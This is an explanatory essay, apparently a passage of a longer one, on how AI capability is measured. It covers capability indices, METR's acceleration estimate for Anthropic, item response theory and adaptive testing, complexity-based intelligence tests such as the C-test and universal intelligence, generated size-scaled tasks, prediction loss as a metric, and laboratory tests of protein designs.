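Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at four measures and found that progress on several of them sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. This agreement makes it less likely that the acceleration is a quirk of one index. It doesn't rule out Lewis's explanation, because the measures that showed acceleration also relied heavily on programming and mathematics. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark whose content didn't change. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

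The size of the steps matters for a finding about how fast Anthropic's models are improving. On 5 November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation of the company. Its report, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, estimates that the models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the baseline was the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

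METR measured this on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. That version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the organisation. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. The estimate also depends on the choice of models. It was about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's newest unreleased models, according to the newsletter thezvi.

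The pace would not have changed in 2024 if each point since then represented about half as much ability as an earlier one. A confidence interval for a trend normally takes the scale as given, so it would not cover this possibility.

METR also based its conclusion on interviews and staff surveys, which were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, and its overall estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Acceleration therefore seems likely, but the uncertainty around the figure of 1.9 is wider than its interval. The newest models are better than earlier ones whether or not the scale's steps are equal.

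### Many questions and few models

Another drawback of using benchmark averages is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles the weight of its questions, because the index counts each half as a full benchmark. Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the equation to individual questions where the data exist, as item response theory normally does.

That creates a new problem, because there are far fewer AI models than questions. A typical human exam has thousands of test-takers and perhaps a hundred questions, whereas the *Lost in Benchmarks* study had 12 models and 41,871 questions. Twelve models can produce only 4,096 different patterns of right and wrong answers, so on average at least ten questions must share each pattern. There is no basis in the data for assigning different difficulties to questions with the same pattern, even if some are really much harder than others.

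Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much this matters. They simulated results under 18,000 sets of conditions, based on six widely used benchmarks, and used four methods to estimate the models' abilities and the questions' properties. Because the results were simulated, they knew the true values and could check each method's estimates against them.

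The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle the size, but their rankings and their estimates for individual questions were sometimes unreliable when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Abilities often don't follow one. For example, a collection of AI models may contain dozens of variants of the same system and a few much stronger models.

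These results are a reason to check how many models a study used and how varied they were before trusting its item curves. They apply less directly to the ECI, which has more models than benchmarks and whose main weakness is missing scores.

### Choosing questions to suit the model

When the estimates are good enough, testers can use them to avoid questions that are too easy or too hard. In adaptive testing, a computer estimates a test-taker's ability after each answer and then picks the question that provides the most information at that level. A right answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one.

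*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* applied item response theory to AI models. It used the answers of 102 language models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of questions in six benchmarks. It then tested six other models with this method, each at 61 to 94 points during training.

To check whether the results held beyond the test itself, the researchers compared models' ranks on one benchmark with their ranks on another meant to measure the same ability. With 10 questions per benchmark, ranks from adaptive testing differed by 10.1 places on average between the two benchmarks, compared with 20.0 for a rival way of choosing the questions. The adaptive estimates also fluctuated less than half as much from one point in training to the next. On MMLU, a test of academic subjects, adaptive testing gave more valid and more stable results than a random selection of fifty times as many questions.

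Adaptive testing lost much of its ranking advantage on longer tests. With 143 questions per benchmark, its ranks were off by 8.6 places, compared with 8.7 for another rival method, though that method's results still fluctuated about three times as much. Adaptive testing is therefore most useful when each answer takes a lot of time or computation, as it does on tasks that take an AI agent hours.

The method also tends to avoid faulty questions. The computer rarely picks questions with low discrimination, and the researchers found that many of these had wrong answer keys.

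They fitted a separate scale for each benchmark, because a single scale across all six gave worse results. This suggests that a single number loses information even when the tests are fairly similar. It doesn't refute the ECI, which covers a much wider range of models and works with averages.

Adaptive testing also makes comparisons depend more on the fitted curve. Two models may answer entirely different questions, so comparing them requires the questions' estimated difficulties rather than the percentage each model got right. Those estimates come from earlier models' answers. If different questions are hard for a new kind of model, the computer will pick the wrong ones for it.

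A computer that selects test questions can choose only from the ones it has, so its estimate of a model's ability is still imprecise when the model is far beyond the hardest question.

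## Scales that do not rest on human performance

An adaptive test runs out of hard questions because somebody has to write them. But a computer can generate ever harder tasks if difficulty comes from a property of the task itself, such as the length of the rule behind a puzzle or the number of digits in a multiplication. Researchers can instead measure a quantity that already has a unit, such as the number of bits a model needs to encode a text. Neither approach requires knowing how well people perform.

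### Puzzles graded by their rules

In the late 1990s José Hernández-Orallo, who later joined Dowe in arguing against giving machines IQ tests, devised the C-test. It uses letter sequences like those in intelligence tests, but a program generates them and grades each one by the complexity of its rule. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a grade of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a grade of 12. It alternates between the letters of a, z, y, x and those of a, c, e, g, so the next letter is g.

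The grade is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a sequence. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. No algorithm can compute this length for every string, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them. The C-test therefore uses a variant by the mathematician Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length. A very slow program can't have the lowest total, so a search for the best one eventually ends.

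The generator must also avoid ambiguous sequences. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. Test designers accept only 10 because they follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest rule that fits the data. In a C-test, the intended rule must be clearly simpler than any rule that predicts a different continuation.

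If complexity is measured in bits, each extra point doubles the number of programs that a blind search must try, so a grade of 12 takes eight times as much searching as a grade of 9. The steps on the scale therefore have a meaning that doesn't depend on human results. When Hernández-Orallo gave the sequences to people, they did worse as the grade rose, and their scores correlated with their results on an ordinary intelligence test.

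That agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't make the C-test a general test for machines. The 960-line program from 2003 could continue number sequences and do almost nothing else. A program that searches for short rules would also score higher on the C-test on a faster computer, with no change in its method.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a broader definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), covering action as well as prediction. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it into a formula:

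Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π (pi) is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions and receives observations and rewards from the environment, μ (mu). In one of the paper's examples, the environment tosses two coins and pays the agent a dollar if it guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, but if they are biased, the agent has to learn the bias from experience.

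V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)). The sum, Σ, includes every environment a computer could simulate whose total reward never exceeds 1. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

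Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A generalist that earns rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 scores 0.138. A specialist that earns 0.2, 0.1 and 1 scores only 0.029, because its only high reward is in the most complex environment, which has the least weight. By the same reasoning, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned high rewards.

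"Universal Intelligence" then describes step-by-step improvements to the table-keeping program. One environment rewards the agent whenever it does something different from last time. A program that records only its current observation can't discover this, but one that also remembers its previous action can. In another environment, the agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom of a slide and a larger one for climbing up and sliding down, so it has to look ahead. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience, has the highest possible score, but no computer could run it.

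Legg and Hutter's scale extends from random behaviour to a theoretical maximum without using people as a reference, and an agent's score doesn't depend on which other agents take the test. The scale weights environments by their complexity rather than their difficulty, because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for applying Occam's razor. A very complex environment can still be easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter suggest that a problem is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex.

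### Objections to the formula

No one can compute K in general, so no one can compute Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their formula to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is useful even though no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random.

A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A program in one general-purpose language can run in another through a translator, so an environment's complexity in the two languages differs by at most the translator's length. But a translator of only 100 bits, about a dozen characters, can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In a language with a one-bit command for chess, chess would have a weight of one half, and Deep Blue could rank among the most intelligent agents.

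Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple languages to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, though they had no fully satisfactory way to pick one. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice can make even AIXI misbehave, and they concluded that the measure is subjective.

The weights also produce a ceiling effect. Suppose environments come in levels of rising complexity, with total weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A system that masters the first ten levels scores 0.9990, and one that masters the first twenty scores 0.999999. The second system may be much more capable, yet it scores only about 0.001 higher. If testers drew environments at random according to these weights, they would need about a thousand draws, on average, to find one that separates the two.

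Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. This criticism seems right for a measure of practical ability. A hospital ward would take an enormously long program to describe, so under such weights competence there would add almost nothing to an agent's score.

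### Giving people and programs the same test

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the universal intelligence formula into a practical test. They generated environments as random programs. If a coin toss decides each bit, a particular n-bit program has probability 2^(−n), so simple environments, which have short programs, appear more often without anyone having to calculate their Kolmogorov complexity, K. The tester runs an agent in many of these environments and averages its rewards. The test ranked several simple learning programs in roughly the expected order, although the scores depend on the chosen programming language.

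Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an adaptive test in 2010. It starts with very simple environments and makes them more complex as the test-taker succeeds, which helps with the ceiling effect.

Legg and Hutter wondered whether a person would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, because the human brain is so specialised for processing information from the senses. In 2011 Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues tried a simplified version of their test on people and on Q-learning, a 1989 algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. Test-takers moved between connected cells in which one object left rewards and another left penalties. The people and the algorithm had similar average scores.

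The test probably left out most of what people are good at, since hardly anyone would conclude that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. Each environment was new and abstract, so knowledge of the world was little help, and simple random environments rarely contain language or other intelligent agents.

But anyone who rejects the test because people should have won is using human performance as the standard again. The formula doesn't mention people, yet researchers still judge whether it measures intelligence partly by whether it ranks people above simple programs. One could argue instead that the test is right and human intelligence is narrower than we think, and the scores alone aren't enough to decide between these views.

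Hernández-Orallo's later paper, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, instead describes 14 abilities drawn from psychology, animal research and AI. Two abilities count as separate if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other, even if they always go together in people. This avoids forcing human categories on machines, but it produces a list of abilities without a unit for measuring them.

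### Tasks with a size

Another approach is to generate tasks of a single kind in increasing sizes. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² small steps, because each digit of one number multiplies each digit of the other. If a system gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of a correct final answer is 0.999 raised to the power n².

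| Digits in each number | Steps | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 90% |
| 30 | 900 | 41% |
| 50 | 2,500 | 8% |

The chance falls to 50% at about 26 digits. Testers can locate this limit precisely because a computer can generate as many problems as they like, with answers. With 1,000 problems at each size near the limit, the estimate would be accurate to about one digit. The test also has no highest level, and a system can't have memorised the answers to freshly generated problems of this size.

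The limit is hard to interpret. If the system's error rate fell from one step in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the limit would rise from 26 digits to 83, although the system may understand multiplication no better than before. The extra digits mainly add more steps rather than harder ones. Given a calculator program, the system could multiply numbers with thousands of digits. The test therefore measures either how reliably the system works by hand or whether it has access to a tool.

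A size parameter can reveal more about reasoning when larger problems require a better method. There are only 12 round trips through five towns, so a system can find the shortest by checking them all. With 30 towns there are more than 10³⁰, too many to check. A system that reliably finds the shortest route through 30 towns must have a better method, though it may be using a program that someone else wrote.

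Sizes in different tasks also have no common unit. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A system that makes one error in 1,000 moves has at least a 50% chance of success with up to 9 discs. With one error in 10,000 moves, that limit rises by a third, to 12 discs. The same improvement in reliability more than triples the limit when size is measured in digits.

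Counting steps in both tasks would give the same tenfold increase, but steps in different tasks aren't equally hard. In 2025 researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on several puzzles of adjustable size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Critics pointed out that models could run out of space to write down all the moves for the largest towers, while a short program can generate them.

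A limit on one task is also a poor guide to limits on others. Hernández-Orallo notes that computers surpassed people at chess in the late 1990s but took another 20 years to reach human level at Go. Generated tasks are therefore best for tracking one well-defined skill under fixed conditions.

### Prediction loss

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Prediction loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

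In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using this quantity to compare models and to set shared limits on AI development. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematical problems in large numbers, all measured on a part of OpenAI's own code that it had kept out of training. Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, the same uncertainty as choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.1.

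Loss has a real unit because a better predictor is also a better compressor. Dividing the loss by ln(2) converts it to bits per token, so 1,000 tokens of this code would take about 1,430 bits to store using GPT-3.5's predictions and about 1,100 using the newer model's. This 23% saving doesn't depend on how well people predict code or on which other models OpenAI tested.

The measure also avoids some of the ceiling and floor effects in benchmarks. Every language model has a prediction loss, which can change gradually even while the model fails every item on a difficult exam. OpenAI argues that the measure is therefore likely to stay informative when today's benchmarks are no longer useful.

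Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.90 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens. A model with longer tokens might divide the same text into only 900, and it would then compress the text equally well with a loss of 1.00 per token. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi raises the concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Reporting bits per character would solve this particular problem.

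Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model trained on more code will usually predict code better, even if it is no better at anything else. For this reason, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) couldn't use loss on a fixed text to compare combinations of training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. It used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, accepting noisier results. OpenAI likewise warns that its measurements on code would be a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

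### Equal loss, unequal ability

Loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can help forecast a model's strength at that point, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures in response to OpenAI's. In *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his comparison of four OpenAI models. The last column uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

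| Model | Prediction loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but they are 22 points apart on the index, nearly as far apart as the original GPT-4 and GPT-5 are on Epoch AI's version. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest index score. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

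OpenAI accepts that loss does not capture improvements made outside pretraining and suggests using it alongside other measurements. OpenAI's main claim is that pretraining creates the abilities that later training brings out. This claim could be true even if loss is a bad way to rank finished models.

Trends in pretraining loss are hard to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's results for models released since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.08, the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, would take 3.6 years at the earlier rate and about six months at the later one.

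This doesn't mean that AI capability is improving seven times as fast. As thezvi observes, OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later stages of training greatly improved the models. Loss understated progress in those years, so comparing its slope before and after February 2026 probably exaggerates the change in overall progress. Pretraining itself may still have accelerated. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts it.

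Even among models with only pretraining, equal falls in loss may not mean equal gains in ability. Part of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer gives a variable, so the lowest achievable loss is above zero. Nobody knows this floor for OpenAI's code. If it were 0.60, GPT-4 would have removed 21% of GPT-3.5's avoidable loss by going from 0.99 to 0.91. Another fall of 0.08, from 0.76 to 0.68, would remove half of the avoidable loss remaining at 0.76. With a floor of 0.30, the same two steps would remove 12% and 17%.

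OpenAI expects small improvements in loss near the floor to correspond to large gains in intelligence. It also expects new "transformative" capabilities to appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. According to thezvi, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Researchers can record the loss at which a capability appeared, but they don't yet have a theory that predicts which will appear next.

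Lewis compares prediction loss to human reaction time. Reaction time is a ratio scale, so someone who responds in 200 milliseconds is twice as fast as someone who takes 400. People with faster reactions also tend to do slightly better on intelligence tests. But nobody would call the first person twice as intelligent, or expect every 50-millisecond improvement to represent the same gain in intelligence. Similarly, a model that needs 23% fewer bits to encode a text is 23% better at compression, but we don't know how much more capable that makes it.

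### Physical results

Some AI systems produce things that a laboratory can test. Biologists can ask a system to design proteins that bind to a chosen target. They then make the proteins and count how many bind. As with a computer-checked proof, the result doesn't depend on an expert's answer key.

A count of successes still has a floor and a ceiling. It also depends on how strongly a design must bind to count and on the target, because some proteins are much easier to bind than others. Selecting designs before the experiment also changes the success rate. Suppose only 1% of a system's designs bind. If it produces 1,000 and another program picks out 20 that include all ten binders, the laboratory will report a success rate of 50%. Without the full procedure, a reader can't tell whether that rate is due to the system that made the designs or the program that filtered them.

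Measuring how strongly each protein binds gives more detail. Biochemists use the dissociation constant, the concentration of free protein at which half of the target molecules are bound. A lower constant means stronger binding, so a system can keep improving on this measure after all its designs bind. But the size of an improvement depends on whether it is measured in concentration or binding energy, both of which are natural choices. Going from 100 to 10 nanomolar is ten times as large a change in concentration as going from 10 to 1, but the two steps are equal in binding energy, at about 1.4 kilocalories per mole each at room temperature.

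Neither unit measures how much better the designer has become, because the last tenfold improvement might require a new idea or only more computing time. This may not matter to a laboratory that just needs a protein that binds. If the success rate for its target rises from 10% to 20%, the laboratory has to make an average of five designs, rather than ten, to get one that works.
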